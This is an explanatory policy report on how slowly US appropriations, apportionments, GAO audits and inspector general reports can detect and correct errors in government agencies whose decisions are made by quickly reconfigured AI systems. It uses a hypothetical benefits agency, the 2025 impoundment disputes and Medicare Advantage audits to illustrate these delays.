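# Budget and audit delays against the speed of change in AI-run government agencies

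## Budgets, audits and the delays they carry

A legislature cannot watch a government agency at work. It votes money for the agency and later reads reports by auditors and other officials on how the agency spent the money and treated the people it serves. In the United States, the main documents are appropriations, financial audits, performance audits and inspector general reports. Many of them reach Congress and the public months or years after the events they describe. The delay mattered less when agencies changed slowly, because a new way of handling claims required a new manual and weeks of training. An agency that decides cases with artificial intelligence (AI) can change its method in days by swapping a model or editing an instruction. Can records that arrive so late still show that an agency has departed from the policies its officials set, in time for someone to correct it?

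### What each record contains

An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum for a stated purpose and period. Under the Constitution, no money may leave the Treasury without one, according to the 2005 budget glossary from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Agencies may not spend more than Congress has appropriated and may use the funds only for the purposes in the law, according to the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026). The president's budget office then releases the money in portions, usually by quarter or by project, and may attach conditions. This step, called apportionment, helps keep funds from running out before the year ends.

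The budget process does not show Congress how an agency decides individual cases. A benefits agency can replace the software that judges eligibility without moving money between accounts. Annual appropriations also cover only about a third of federal spending in a typical year. Standing laws control the rest, including Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid and unemployment benefits, so the annual vote does not determine what much of the benefit system pays out. Agencies also start drafting a budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) pointed out that this requires them to forecast a technology that will have changed by then.

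According to GAO's *Types of GAGAS Engagements*, part of the standards that government auditors follow, a financial auditor gives an opinion on whether an agency's financial statements present its position fairly. The auditor also reports on controls over financial reporting and on compliance with laws that materially affect the statements. If an agency wrongly refuses a thousand claims, its accounts can still be accurate, because they show no payment on those claims and none was made.

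A performance audit is much better suited to finding those thousand people. Under the same standards, it may determine whether a program meets its goals, complies with the law, or distributes benefits to citizens according to eligibility. Its intended readers are the agency's managers, the bodies that oversee them and, through them, the public. But a program gets a performance audit only if a law requires it, someone requests it, or the auditors choose the subject.

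Congress created GAO in 1921 and mostly decides what it examines. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Brown (2026), the office's acting head, told a Senate subcommittee that congressional requests and mandates take up 95 percent or more of its resources. *Congress Must Protect the GAO from Executive Overreach*, by the watchdog group POGO, puts the requests at more than 600 a year on average. Brown's budget would pay for about a tenth fewer staff than GAO had at the end of fiscal 2024. GAO also has no enforcement powers, as Washington Technology's *Under fire, GAO explains its mission to Congress* (2025) noted. It can publish its findings and testify, but Congress or the agency has to act on them.

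An inspector general (IG) works inside an agency but independently of it. The agency's head cannot ordinarily stop an IG's audit or investigation, and the IG reports to both that head and Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counted 70 IGs. By law, they audit and investigate their agencies, recommend improvements, and keep the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" of serious problems. They investigate misconduct by individuals and also carry out inspections, which usually cover one aspect of a program or one facility. Audits must meet stricter evidence requirements than inspections, which is presumably part of why audits are slow.

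The law sets short deadlines for the last steps of an IG's work. Most IGs must post an audit online within three days of sending the final version to the agency's head. When an IG finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the IG must tell the head immediately, and the head has seven days to pass the report to Congress unaltered. But these deadlines start only once somebody has noticed the problem or the audit is finished, and no comparable deadline covers the months between those two points. Even after publication, according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank, agencies are expected to carry out the recommendations of GAO and the IGs but have no statutory duty to do so.

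### Drift, reconfiguration and four dates

Drift occurs when an agency's conduct departs from the law, or from its officials' direction, without an authorised person having decided that it should. Reconfiguration is any change, authorised or not, in the models, instructions, rules or workflows by which an agency acts. Reconfiguration often causes drift. For example, an official may approve a new version of a document-reading model because it is faster, and the new version may then misread a common pay slip. If the agency refuses benefits to people with that pay slip as a result, the refusals are drift, because the official authorised the new version but nobody decided that those people should lose their benefits. Drift can also occur without reconfiguration, if employers change the pay slip and the old software cannot read it. A director who knowingly orders staff to refuse valid claims breaks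 the law, but this is not drift, because the director decided on it.

From outside, drift and an authorised change can look the same. If approvals fall by a tenth in March, the director may have tightened the proof of residence that applicants must show, as the law allows, or a model update may have started rejecting genuine leases. Spending drops by the same amount either way. To tell the two apart, an auditor has to find out who approved what, on which day, and what they expected to happen.

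AI systems may leave a thin audit trail. When an ordinary database query gives an odd result, staff can retrace the logic step by step. Brookings observed that the reasons behind an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit may be harder to explain or reproduce, which complicates audits. Some of the evidence may also never enter official files. *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) describes new guidance on which AI-related materials agencies should preserve. An agency could keep every record the law requires and still have trouble reconstructing what its system did on a given day.

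Four dates can describe such an episode. The change date is the day the agency's conduct changed. The detection date is the day someone able to report the change first noticed it. The publication date is the day an official finding reached the legislature or the public, and the correction date is the day the conduct stopped or the agency put it right. Latency is the time from the change date to any of the later dates. The term is of little use unless the later date is specified, since an agency can have a short detection latency and a very long correction latency.

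### A worked example

In a hypothetical benefits agency, a supplier installs a new version of the model that reads applicants' documents on 1 February. The new version fails to recognise a common form of lease, and the eligibility system starts refusing a hundred valid claims a day. Each refused applicant gets a letter about missing proof of address, but none of them can see that anything has changed. Some appeal. On 20 April a supervisor in the appeals office notices that the same form of lease keeps appearing in the refusals her office overturns, and she tells the IG. The IG's auditors plan the audit, draw and test a sample of cases, send the agency a draft report for comment and publish the final report on 1 March of the next year. The agency goes back to the old version a month later.

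| Date | Event | Latency from the change date | Valid claims refused by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Change | – | 0 |
| 20 April | Detection | 78 days | 7,800 |
| 1 March, next year | Publication | 393 days | 39,300 |
| 1 April, next year | Correction | 424 days | 42,400 |

The delays add up to 424 days: 78 to notice the problem, 315 to investigate and publish, and 31 to act. Although nobody in the story was idle, about three quarters of the damage came after a responsible person knew that something was wrong, while the auditors were doing what their standards require.

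The other records would have helped very little. Appropriation limits guard against overspending, but refusing valid claims leaves money unspent. The financial auditors would have found every payment correctly booked.

An agency need not wait for an audit report to be published before correcting an error. If the supervisor had been authorized to restore the old model the morning after she spotted the pattern, the correction latency would have been 79 days. The IG's report would still have appeared on day 393, and the agency could have used it to find the 7,900 people who were owed money.

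A second reconfiguration would make things worse. Suppose the supplier replaces the model again on 1 September, and the new one reads leases properly but makes errors on foreign birth certificates. The auditors are then halfway through testing a system the agency no longer runs. Their March report accurately describes the previous model's errors on leases, but it recommends a repair that is no longer needed and doesn't mention the birth certificates. Paper-based agencies could have had this problem too, but they seldom rewrote their procedures twice during one audit.

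### How much of an agency AI runs

Agencies can be AI-run to different degrees. At the low end, a single automated system decides one kind of case, such as whether a claim looks fraudulent, and staff do everything else. That system may be ordinary software with fixed rules, which can refuse people just as fast as machine learning can. In the middle, models handle several linked steps, such as reading the documents, scoring the claim and drafting the letter, while officials approve the results or check a sample. At the high end, AI agents do most of the agency's work. These systems carry out multi-step tasks with their own access to files and tools, and a few officials would direct them and read their reports.

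Today's US agencies are near the low end. The best evidence is the AI use case inventory, a public list of the AI uses that agencies disclose each year. In the 2025 inventories, Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies, five times the number for 2023. Of those with a known stage of deployment, nearly 60 percent were at the pilot stage or earlier. Agencies labelled 445 of the uses "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome. These counts do not measure how much of the work AI does, because a chatbot that tidies up memos and a system that screens every applicant for benefits each appear as one entry.

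Officials differ on how much further to go. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported that Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programs and security at the Department of Agriculture, said his department no longer had the resources for a human in the loop after cuts to staff and contracts. A human in the loop is a person who oversees the AI's work as it happens. Rojas wanted tools that would "do the work, and then report back to us", though with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks they run on. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, favored keeping humans in the loop. A State Department official described a much more modest use of AI, a chatbot that saves employees about two hours a week. If departments took Rojas's route, they would move well up the scale, and fewer people would be able to notice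 a fault like the one with the leases.

The inventories also lag behind agencies' use of AI. Agencies compile them once a year from their own reports, and Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information about risk management. The Small Business Administration had used machine learning since at least 2021, when it deployed a tool to detect fraud in pandemic loans. According to FedScoop, the agency took years to publish its legally required inventory, and it had discontinued the tool by the time GAO wrote about the lapse. GAO's own work also lags. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which GAO published in April, gave a figure for the growth in agencies' use of AI from 2023 to 2024.

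### Late but useful, or too late

Audits sometimes lead to improvements even when they come late. In 2014 the inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs found that 27 percent of calls to a hotline for homeless veterans went straight to an answering machine. The department reportedly removed the machine and rearranged shifts to cover the busy hours. The audit came too late for veterans who had already missed help, but the department still ran the hotline and could change how it answered later calls.

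The Niskanen Center also describes a less successful case. In March 2026 the inspector general at the Department of Health and Human Services reported that a Medicare contractor had received more than $4 million in overpayments in 2018 and 2019. The contractor disagreed with the recommendation to repay the money, and the Niskanen Center expects that taxpayers will never recover it. The center would prefer that overseers engage early with new programs, in some cases close to real time, and leave the full audit for later. Some auditors already run automated tests on transactions as they occur, a practice known as continuous auditing. Slower audits are still useful because a finding that an agency or contractor is going to dispute needs solid evidence.

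Whether a report comes too late therefore depends on what it can still accomplish, as well as its age. A report that appears while the faulty configuration is still in use can change what the agency does. If the agency has already changed the configuration, the report can still help people get what they are owed, provided someone can identify them and money can repair the loss. Otherwise, it can only inform Congress of what happened. Reconfiguring every few weeks leaves less time for a report to influence the agency, without making the audit any faster.

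## The US federal budget calendar as record and as lever

The federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. *The Executive Budget Process* (Fiorentino and Riccard, 2024) divides the work on each year's budget into three phases: the president and the agencies prepare a request, Congress considers it and passes spending laws, and the agencies spend the money. The phases of different years overlap, so in the summer of 2026 a typical agency was spending its 2026 money, defending its 2027 request in Congress and drafting its request for 2028.

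### Fiscal 2026 and 2027, step by step

Planning usually begins in spring, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, sends agencies its guidance. The agencies submit their requests in September. For fiscal 2027, OMB's *Section 25—Summary of Requirements* (2025) set the date at 8 September 2025. OMB gives its decisions around the end of November, a step officials call passback, and the agencies then enter final figures in OMB's database. OMB planned to end their access on 6 January 2026.

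By law, the president must send the budget to Congress by the first Monday in February, but presidents often miss the date without penalty. OMB's *Budget FY 2027* (2026) is dated 3 April, 60 days late. The delay was longer the year before. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (2025), President Trump sent Congress an outline on 2 May 2025 and had still not sent the full request three weeks later.

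Congress then works on twelve appropriations bills, each covering a group of agencies. If a bill is not law by 1 October, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, which mostly extends the previous year's funding for weeks or months. Without one, funding lapses and the affected agencies must stop all work except tasks such as protecting life and property.

| Step | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
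| Planning begins | Spring 2024 | Spring 2025 |
| Agencies' requests to OMB | September 2024 | 8 September 2025 |
| President's budget due | 3 February 2025 | 2 February 2026 |
| President's budget sent | Outline on 2 May 2025 | 3 April 2026 |
| Fiscal year begins | 1 October 2025 | 1 October 2026 |
| First stopgap | 12 November 2025, after a 43-day lapse | Early September 2026, before the year began |
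| Full-year funding | In stages, 12 November 2025 to 30 April 2026 | None by 30 November 2026 |
| Fiscal year ends | 30 September 2026 | 30 September 2027 |
| Budget with actual spending due | 1 February 2027 | 7 February 2028 |

*Appropriations Watch*, published by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, lists three funding lapses in fiscal 2026. The first ran from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and the second from 31 January to 3 February 2026. The third affected only the Department of Homeland Security and ran from 14 February to 30 April, when the last of the twelve appropriations bills became law, seven months into the fiscal year. A lapse also stops some oversight. During the first one, GAO's website carried a notice that the office could not publish reports and that the vast majority of its staff were not permitted to work.

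For fiscal 2027, House subcommittees took up their first appropriations bills on 17 April 2026, two weeks after the budget arrived. *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026) reports that by 1 September the House had passed three of the twelve bills and the Senate's committee had not finished any. Leaders of both parties had expected the delay. The House passed a stopgap on 21 July, the Senate amended it on 8 August, and the House accepted the changes on 1 September. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections* reported the signature that week.

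That stopgap runs out on 11 December 2026. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* on 30 November that Congress had not completed the twelve bills and that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. The White House has reportedly suggested that the new stopgap end on 31 March, while some Democrats prefer February. If the White House gets its date, agencies will operate for the first half of fiscal 2027 largely at fiscal 2026 funding levels, which they began planning nearly three years earlier.

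Once a spending law passes, OMB has 30 days to apportion the money. Agencies then make obligations, which are binding commitments such as hiring someone or signing a contract, and pay the bills later. After the fiscal year ends, an agency can keep paying old obligations from an expired account for five more years.

### One change, followed through the records

Suppose an agency of 5,000 people has a claims unit of 100. On 1 February 2026 it replaces the unit with AI agents that read the files, decide the claims and write the letters. The director approved the change, but the agents could later misapply the rules. The unit's staff, whose pay and benefits averaged $120,000 each, leave the agency. The account that paid them received its full-year funding in the law of 3 February.

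| Date | Record | What it could show | Latency from the change date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | Fiscal 2027 request to OMB, not public | A planned redesign that saves money, or a significant staff cut | Before the change |
| By 17 January 2026 | Notice to the appropriations committees, if the agency's law requires one | Work moved from federal staff to a contractor | Before the change |
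| By 9 March 2026 | Public apportionment | Dollars released, by quarter or project | 36 days |
| After 31 March 2026 | Quarterly report on budget execution | Slightly lower obligations | At least 58 days |
| 3 April 2026 | President's budget for fiscal 2027 | Estimates for 2026, probably made before the change | 61 days |
| September 2026 | Fiscal 2028 request to OMB, not public | Fewer staff, with a reason | About 7 months |
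| 1 February 2027 (due) | President's budget for fiscal 2028 | The first actual 2026 figures for staff and types of spending | 365 days |

The request to OMB has the most useful instructions. OMB's *Section 51—Basic Justification Materials* (2025) tells agencies to justify significant changes in staffing and to identify any redesign of their work that results from investments in information technology and yields savings. A careful agency might therefore write a paragraph in September 2025 explaining that software would take over the claims. But the request goes to the president's own budget office, and the agency and OMB decide whether the material Congress sees includes the explanation. If the director had the idea in December, the agency would have to wait until the following September to include it in a request.

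The notice to the appropriations committees could be the first record to reach Congress. Fiorentino and Riccard quote a 2023 provision that barred the Department of Homeland Security from moving funds within an account to contract out federal employees' work unless it notified the committees 15 days ahead. An agency under the same rule would have to notify them by 17 January. Its lawyers might say that no notice was due. If the software runs under an existing contract, the agency may not have to move any funds, and it isn't obvious that a federal office using software has contracted anything out. The provision also covered staff cuts of 10 percent or more, but this unit is 2 percent of the agency.

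The public budget released on 3 April may not show a change made two months earlier, because OMB's timetable had agencies finishing their figures on 6 January. The late release may have left time for revisions, but OMB doesn't promise them. In the notes to one budget volume, OMB warned that its detailed estimates and staffing figures "may not reflect all of the management and administrative actions underway or planned".

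The first budget with actual staffing figures is due on 1 February 2027, exactly a year after the change. If it arrives as late as its predecessor, the publication latency will be 425 days. The change will appear in two parts of the agency's accounts, neither labelled "AI agents". One is the line for full-time equivalent employment, which converts hours worked into a number of full-time jobs. The other is the "object classification" table, which sorts spending into pay, contracts, equipment and the like. Because the unit worked four months of the fiscal year, the agency would report about 67 fewer full-time equivalents and roughly $8 million less in pay. In an agency of 5,000, both changes come to 1.3 percent, about what a slow year for hiring would produce.

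A reader could find a trace of the change in those figures, but would have no reason to look without already knowing about it. The yearly AI use case inventory, required under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), is more likely to list the system, but it is not a budget document.

### Changes that cost nothing

Even that slight trace appears only if the staff leave. If the agency moves the 100 people to its call center, their pay stays in the same account under the same heading, and the 2026 figures are what they would have been anyway.

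AI software also need not add a line to the budget. Suppose an agency signed a three-year contract in 2024 for a system that manages its case files, and the supplier adds AI agents to the product in January 2026 at no extra charge. The agency recorded the obligation when it signed, and turning on the agents creates no new one. USAspending.gov, the government's public spending site, still lists an award for case-management software. A new contract would probably be easier to trace there, since the site lists the supplier and the amount, but the amount can be as low as the $1 some AI companies have charged agencies for their models.

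This result follows from the structure of appropriations, which has been sensible for decades. Congress usually gives an agency a lump sum for an account, and committee reports divide it into programs, projects and activities. Within one of those, the agency can generally move money between salaries, rent and contracts without telling Congress first. Processing claims is the same activity before and after 1 February. The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* lists a ban on new activities among the standard terms of a stopgap, but the ban would presumably not stop the change either, since only the method is new.

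OMB's 2025 instructions no longer ask agencies for a separate statement of technology resources with each budget request. In 2026, however, OMB ordered extra reports on technology spending, to run through October. ExecutiveGov's *OMB Issues Memo to Boost CIO Oversight of Federal IT Spending* described them as a way to find waste and fraud. Such reports can help identify an expensive system that does little, but they are less suited to catching a free system that decides every claim.

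### The fast record: public apportionments

One budget record does appear within days. Since 2022 the law has required OMB to post each apportionment on a public website within two business days of approving it, along with any footnotes, which can set conditions on the money. Congress made the rule permanent in the spending law for fiscal 2023.

The rule came out of a dispute over military aid for Ukraine, which OMB held back in the summer of 2019 using apportionment footnotes that were not public at the time. GAO ruled on 16 January 2020 that the hold had broken the law, 108 days after fiscal 2019 ended. Under the newer rule, anyone could have read the footnotes the week OMB issued them.

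But the speed does not help much for the claims unit. OpenOMB, a site that republishes apportionments, has one from 2026 for the Pentagon's inspector general. It replaces a stopgap amount of $179 million with total resources of $522 million and divides the new total into quarterly amounts, a lump sum and expected reimbursements. According to a footnote, a transfer of $38,000 never went through. Despite this detail, nothing in the document concerns what the office does with the money. An apportionment for the claims agency would look the same whether people or software decided the claims, unless OMB chose to write a condition about it.

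The record was also easy to take down. In late March 2025 OMB took the website offline, arguing that apportionments contain sensitive information about decisions still in progress. GAO rejected that justification, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. On 21 July a federal district judge in Washington ordered OMB to restore the data, and it was back online in mid-August. Data that the law requires OMB to post within two business days had been missing for nearly five months, most of the period in which the administration was withholding the funds described below. Since then, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, an ethics group, has alleged that officials were using footnotes to hide details of how they release money, Nextgov reported.

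### Riders, cuts and conditions

If Congress does learn of the claims unit and objects, it can attach a rider, a condition in a spending law, that bars the agency from using any funds to let software refuse a claim without human review. A rider can work quickly. On 29 May 2026 OMB published a proposed rule that would change how agencies award grants. On 8 August, 71 days later, the Senate added a rider to the stopgap that bars OMB from putting the rule into effect while the stopgap lasts. The president signed the stopgap in early September.

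But that case had advantages the claims unit lacks. OMB had to publish its rule as a proposal first, so opponents could read it before it took effect. Congress also happened to be writing a bill that both parties badly wanted to pass. If a House member had instead put a rider about the claims unit into one of the regular bills that the committee approved in June, the rider would still have no force in December, ten months after the change. It might become law in February or March 2027, if the Senate agreed to it. Even the rider on grants expires with the stopgap on 11 December unless Congress renews it.

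Refusing to fund an agency is a much blunter tool. The Homeland Security lapse began with a dispute over money for immigration enforcement and border operations. It lasted 76 days and cut off the whole department's normal funding, including for parts not in dispute. The bill that ended it left out the disputed money, which the majority then tried to provide through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A legislator worried about one claims system would be unlikely to refuse funding for the whole agency.

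A smaller cut might even backfire. If Congress takes $5 million from the claims agency because it objects to the agents, the agency would save little by switching them off, since they cost almost nothing, and more by laying off the staff who handle appeals. An agency with its own income is even harder to control through appropriations. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, had a fund of penalties collected from people it accused of fraud.

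Committees also have an informal lever, the "hold". When a law requires an agency to give notice of a spending change, a committee may respond by asking the agency not to go ahead. Holds have no basis in statute, and since a 1983 Supreme Court decision against legislative vetoes, agencies may not regard even a written requirement for committee approval as binding. They often comply anyway because the same committee decides on their next appropriation. This works reasonably well between people who expect to deal with one another for years, but a committee can't place a hold until it receives notice.

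OMB can act faster than Congress. It could approve the agency's next apportionment with a footnote that releases the money only after the agency has tested the agents on a sample of old claims. The public would see the condition within two business days, and the agency would have to report it to the appropriations committees. But GAO held in the Ukraine case that a president may not use apportionment to replace Congress's priorities with his own. A condition meant to make an agency apply the law correctly seems easier to defend, although someone at OMB would still need to know that there was something to test.

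### The funds withheld in 2025

Congress's power over money also depends on agencies spending what it appropriates. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits when the president can withhold that money. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* describes the two kinds of withholding the law allows, both of which the president must report to Congress in a special message. A deferral delays spending for a limited set of reasons, which do not include disagreement with the policy, and it cannot last beyond the end of the fiscal year. A rescission cancels the money permanently, and only Congress can enact one. After proposing a rescission, the president may withhold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session. If Congress has not approved the rescission by then, the president must make the money available for the agency to spend.

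In 2025 the Trump administration withheld money from many programs without sending such messages. The withholding was deliberate and not drift, but it shows how quickly the law can change an agency's conduct once the facts are known. Brookings reported that GAO was conducting 39 investigations by April, and these are some of the decisions that followed.

| Program | What happened | GAO decision | Days left in the fiscal year |
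|---|---|---|---|
| Museum and library grants | Withheld after a presidential order of 14 March | 16 June: violation | 106 |
| Head Start preschools | Payments at about 65 percent of the previous year's, mid-January to mid-April | 23 July: violation | 69 |
| Energy grants for schools | New awards delayed for a policy review | 31 July: violation for 2025 funds only | 61 |
| Medical research grants (NIH) | $8 billion less committed than a year earlier, February to June | 5 August: violation | 56 |
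| Emergency management grants (FEMA), 2025 funds | Some programs withheld or delayed | 15 September: violation for some programs | 15 |
| Emergency management grants (FEMA), earlier funds | Withheld | 29 September: violation | 1 |

Of the ten recent decisions on GAO's page, four found a violation by the administration, two were mixed and four found no violation. The museum and library agency never answered GAO's questions, so *Institute of Museum and Library Services—Applicability of the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) relied on sworn testimony, court cases, the agency's website and USAspending.gov. Public spending data were useful because the conduct in dispute was a change in spending. For the medical research grants, the totals clearly showed the $8 billion fall that The Washington Times (2025) reported from GAO's decision.

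GAO's decisions still came months after the withholding began, and the delay mattered because appropriations can expire. GAO published the first of its two FEMA decisions, *Department of Homeland Security–Application of the Impoundment Control Act*, on 15 September. It warned that some of the money would expire at the end of the fiscal year and urged the agency to commit it before then. GAO published the second on 29 September, one day before the fiscal year ended. Some of the other programs had funds that lasted longer, or time to catch up. Axios (2025) noted that the health department told GAO it had lifted a pause on the notices required for reviewing research grants, but gave no current figures for what it had committed.

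The administration disputes GAO's authority as well as its conclusions. OMB's *Summary of Changes* (2025), which lists the year's revisions to its budget instructions, describes GAO as a legislative agency whose opinions do not bind the executive branch. Migrant Insider's *DHS Mass Layoffs Pass Legal Muster—But Other Trump Funding Blocks Don’t* reports that in May 2025 OMB told GAO it would cooperate only where this did not interfere with the president's agenda, and called GAO's inquiries "voluminous, burdensome and inappropriately invasive". OMB's director, Russell Vought, had told senators in January that he agreed with the president that the 1974 act is unconstitutional.

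The president did use the act's own procedure twice that year. On 3 June he asked Congress to cancel about $9 billion, mostly in foreign aid. The 45 days ran to 18 July. Congress passed most of the request that day, and the president signed it on 24 July. On 28 August he asked Congress to cancel another $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The 45 days for this request would end on 12 October at the earliest, but the money expired on 30 September. If he could withhold the money for the whole period, it would expire without Congress agreeing to cancel it.

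Critics call this a pocket rescission. GAO has held since 2018 that the act does not permit it: unless Congress votes to cancel the money, the agency must have it back early enough to spend it sensibly. The act does set a 45-day period without mentioning the end of the fiscal year, and the administration argued that the president may therefore withhold funds for 45 days after any request, even one made late in the year. But on that reading, a president could cancel any expiring appropriation by waiting until mid-August to make the request, which is hard to reconcile with a law that leaves rescissions to Congress.

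The courts did not settle the question before the money expired. On 3 September a district judge in Washington, ruling for aid groups that had sued, ordered the administration to commit the funds by the end of the month. On 26 September the Supreme Court suspended that order as it applied to about $4 billion of the funds. The justices wrote that the government had made a sufficient showing, at that early stage, that the 1974 act barred the groups' suit. This emergency order was not a final ruling on pocket rescissions, but the funds expired four days later.

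The act lets GAO sue for the release of money, but GAO must first send Congress an explanation and then wait 25 days while Congress is in session. GAO published its review of the August request on 12 September, so even if it had sent the explanation that day, it could not have sued until 7 October. The wait is a modest delay for a withholding that begins in February, but it makes the remedy nearly useless for one that begins in late August. A GAO spokesperson told MeriTalk that a lawsuit was a "last resort".

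None of this would apply to the claims unit anyway. On 31 July 2025, GAO decided that the Department of Homeland Security had not broken the act by laying off most of the staff of three oversight offices, including the one for civil rights. GAO reasoned that a layoff meant to save money is lawful under the act as long as the agency spends the savings on other things the appropriation allows. An agency that replaced 100 claims staff with software on 1 February could spend the $8 million on new laptops and still comply.

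## How long audits and inspector general reports take

The claims agency's budget would not show whether its software applied the rules correctly, so an auditor or investigator has to examine the decisions themselves. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* lists 98 percent of GAO's products as on time, but that figure comes from a survey of GAO's clients in Congress and does not measure how long the work takes. A two-year audit can presumably count as on time if the committee that asked for it expected to wait two years. Studies of particular offices and the dates in individual reports are more informative about how long audits take.

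### From plan to publication

An IG's office usually works from a yearly plan and can add projects during the year. HHS OIG's *Recent Activity*, a running list from the IG's office at the Department of Health and Human Services, shows six projects announced on 15 January 2026 and four more on 17 February. One of the January projects is an audit of contracts that the department terminated in fiscal 2025. That year had ended 107 days earlier, so some of the terminations could have been more than a year old when the audit began.

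Ideally, an office would review the programs most likely to go wrong. GAO's *DHS Office of Inspector General* (2021) recommended that the IG at the Department of Homeland Security assess the risks of the department's programs and base its yearly plan on the results. The IG agreed. By August 2025 the office had asked the department's components for their lists of risks and formed a team to assess them, but it had not finished the assessment. It did score individual staff proposals for risk, which helps rank them but cannot identify a risky program that nobody proposed reviewing.

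After selecting a subject, auditors notify the agency and arrange a first meeting, called the entrance conference. GAO expects agencies to schedule it within 14 days and hold it within 30. In a 2020 review, GAO found that the Pentagon was late 29 percent of the time at first and 11 percent by the end.

The auditors then do fieldwork, requesting records, interviewing staff and testing cases. This is often the longest stage, and it can get longer. In fiscal 2017, only 8 of the 102 audit projects that the homeland security IG completed had taken more than 18 months. In fiscal 2020, 35 of 67 had. GAO found that the office had not tried to learn why it was completing fewer audits and taking longer over them. The office has since set target times for each type of project and built a dashboard to track them.

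Near the end of an audit, the auditors hold an exit conference to check their facts with the agency and then send it a draft. GAO generally allows between 7 and 30 days for comments. From May to November 2024, the Pentagon took 42 days on average to comment, up from 34 in early 2023, and its comments were late on 45 of 82 reports. It asked for six extensions on one report and missed every new deadline. GAO took what it called the unusual step of publishing three reports without waiting for the department's comments. The Pentagon said reviews by its senior leaders caused the most delay.

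An average overrun of 12 days matters little in an audit that takes a year. But in the worst case the Pentagon took 182 days to respond, and an agency that changed its software every month could have changed it six times in that period. Skipping agency comments would save time but make reports somewhat less accurate. The homeland security IG had to retract several reports in the years before GAO's review because they did not meet professional standards, and department officials had little confidence that the office would correct factual errors before publishing.

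Publication can add a few more weeks. GAO dated one of its 2026 reports 14 May and released it to the public on 15 June.

### Payments from 2018, a report from 2026

The Medicare case that the Niskanen Center criticized shows how these stages add up. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide Medicare coverage, and Medicare pays them more for sicker enrollees, based on diagnosis codes the insurers collect from doctors and hospitals. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* (2026) examined whether medical records supported the codes that one insurer, Gateway Health Plan, had submitted.

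The auditors used data mining to find diagnoses that were probably wrong. For example, if a doctor had recorded an acute stroke but no hospital had billed for one, the patient had probably had the stroke in an earlier year, and Gateway should not have received extra money for it. Medical reviewers read the records for a sample of 286 enrollee-years, each covering one person for one year. The records did not support the codes in 232 of them. From this sample, the auditors estimated that Gateway had been overpaid by at least $4.3 million.

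| Step | Date | Time since the last payment |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors make the diagnoses | 2017 and 2018 | – |
| Medicare pays Gateway | 2018 and 2019 | 0 |
| Audit work begins | June 2022 | 2.5 years |
| Audit work ends | July 2025 | 5.6 years |
| Publication | March 2026 | 6.2 years |

The audit report was published more than eight years after the earliest payments it covered. The audit itself took less than half of that time. When it began, the newest payment data the auditors had was from 2018 and 2019.

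Gateway asked whether the gap had made the diagnoses hard to verify. HHS OIG replied that it had not, since insurers must keep their records for ten years. The late audit could therefore still establish what had happened, but it was less useful for changing later payments. Medicare had calculated the 2018 and 2019 payments with two successive versions of its formula, and by January 2026 HHS OIG was announcing a study of two later versions. The auditors recommended that Gateway look for similar errors after 2019 and refund the money. Gateway disagreed with that recommendation and with the two others.

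In the same month, HHS OIG published a similar audit of another insurer, Priority Health, covering the same two years. The office estimated overpayments of at least $4.4 million, and Priority also rejected all the recommendations.

### After publication

GAO then checks the status of each recommendation at least once a year and closes it when the agency has implemented it or GAO no longer expects it to. In fiscal 2025, by GAO's count, agencies had implemented 77 percent of past recommendations, short of its 80 percent target. The rate was 70 percent the year before, but the increase may not reflect an improvement, because in 2025 GAO began counting what agencies had done after five years instead of four. It made the change because problems had become more complex and took longer to fix.

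Five years is a very long time to take to fix an error in an AI model, though it may be reasonable for reorganizing a department or replacing an old computer system. GAO illustrates its method with an agency that agreed to a recommendation in 2021 and changed its practice in fiscal 2025. If the recommendation had concerned a model that the agency replaced twice a year, the agency would have replaced it about eight times by then.

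IGs' recommendations can stay open for a long time too. HHS OIG's *Recommendations Tracker* listed 1,051 unimplemented recommendations in September 2026. HHS OIG's page on the Gateway audit showed the refund recommendation as still open, with an update due on 20 October. IGs can also be slow to carry out recommendations made to them. The homeland security IG agreed to all 21 of GAO's recommendations in June 2021 and had fully carried out 12 by early 2026.

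Congress can speed up the process by questioning an agency's head in public, but it has been asking GAO for testimony less often. GAO's senior staff testified 46 times in fiscal 2025, about half the target of 90, partly because committees held fewer hearings.

### Semiannual reports and faster alerts

Each IG must also report to Congress every six months on the office's work as a whole, for periods ending on 31 March and 30 September. These semiannual reports list the audits the office has issued, the serious problems it found and the recommendations the agency has not carried out. According to Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026), the IG has a month to give the report to the agency's head, who has 30 days to send it to Congress and 60 more to make it public.

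If everyone used all the time available, the public would see a semiannual report 121 days after the period ended. A problem that an IG uncovered on 1 April could then take about ten months to reach the public through that report. The public usually learns of a finished audit earlier, because most IGs must post audits online within three days. The semiannual report is more useful for learning which old problems remain.

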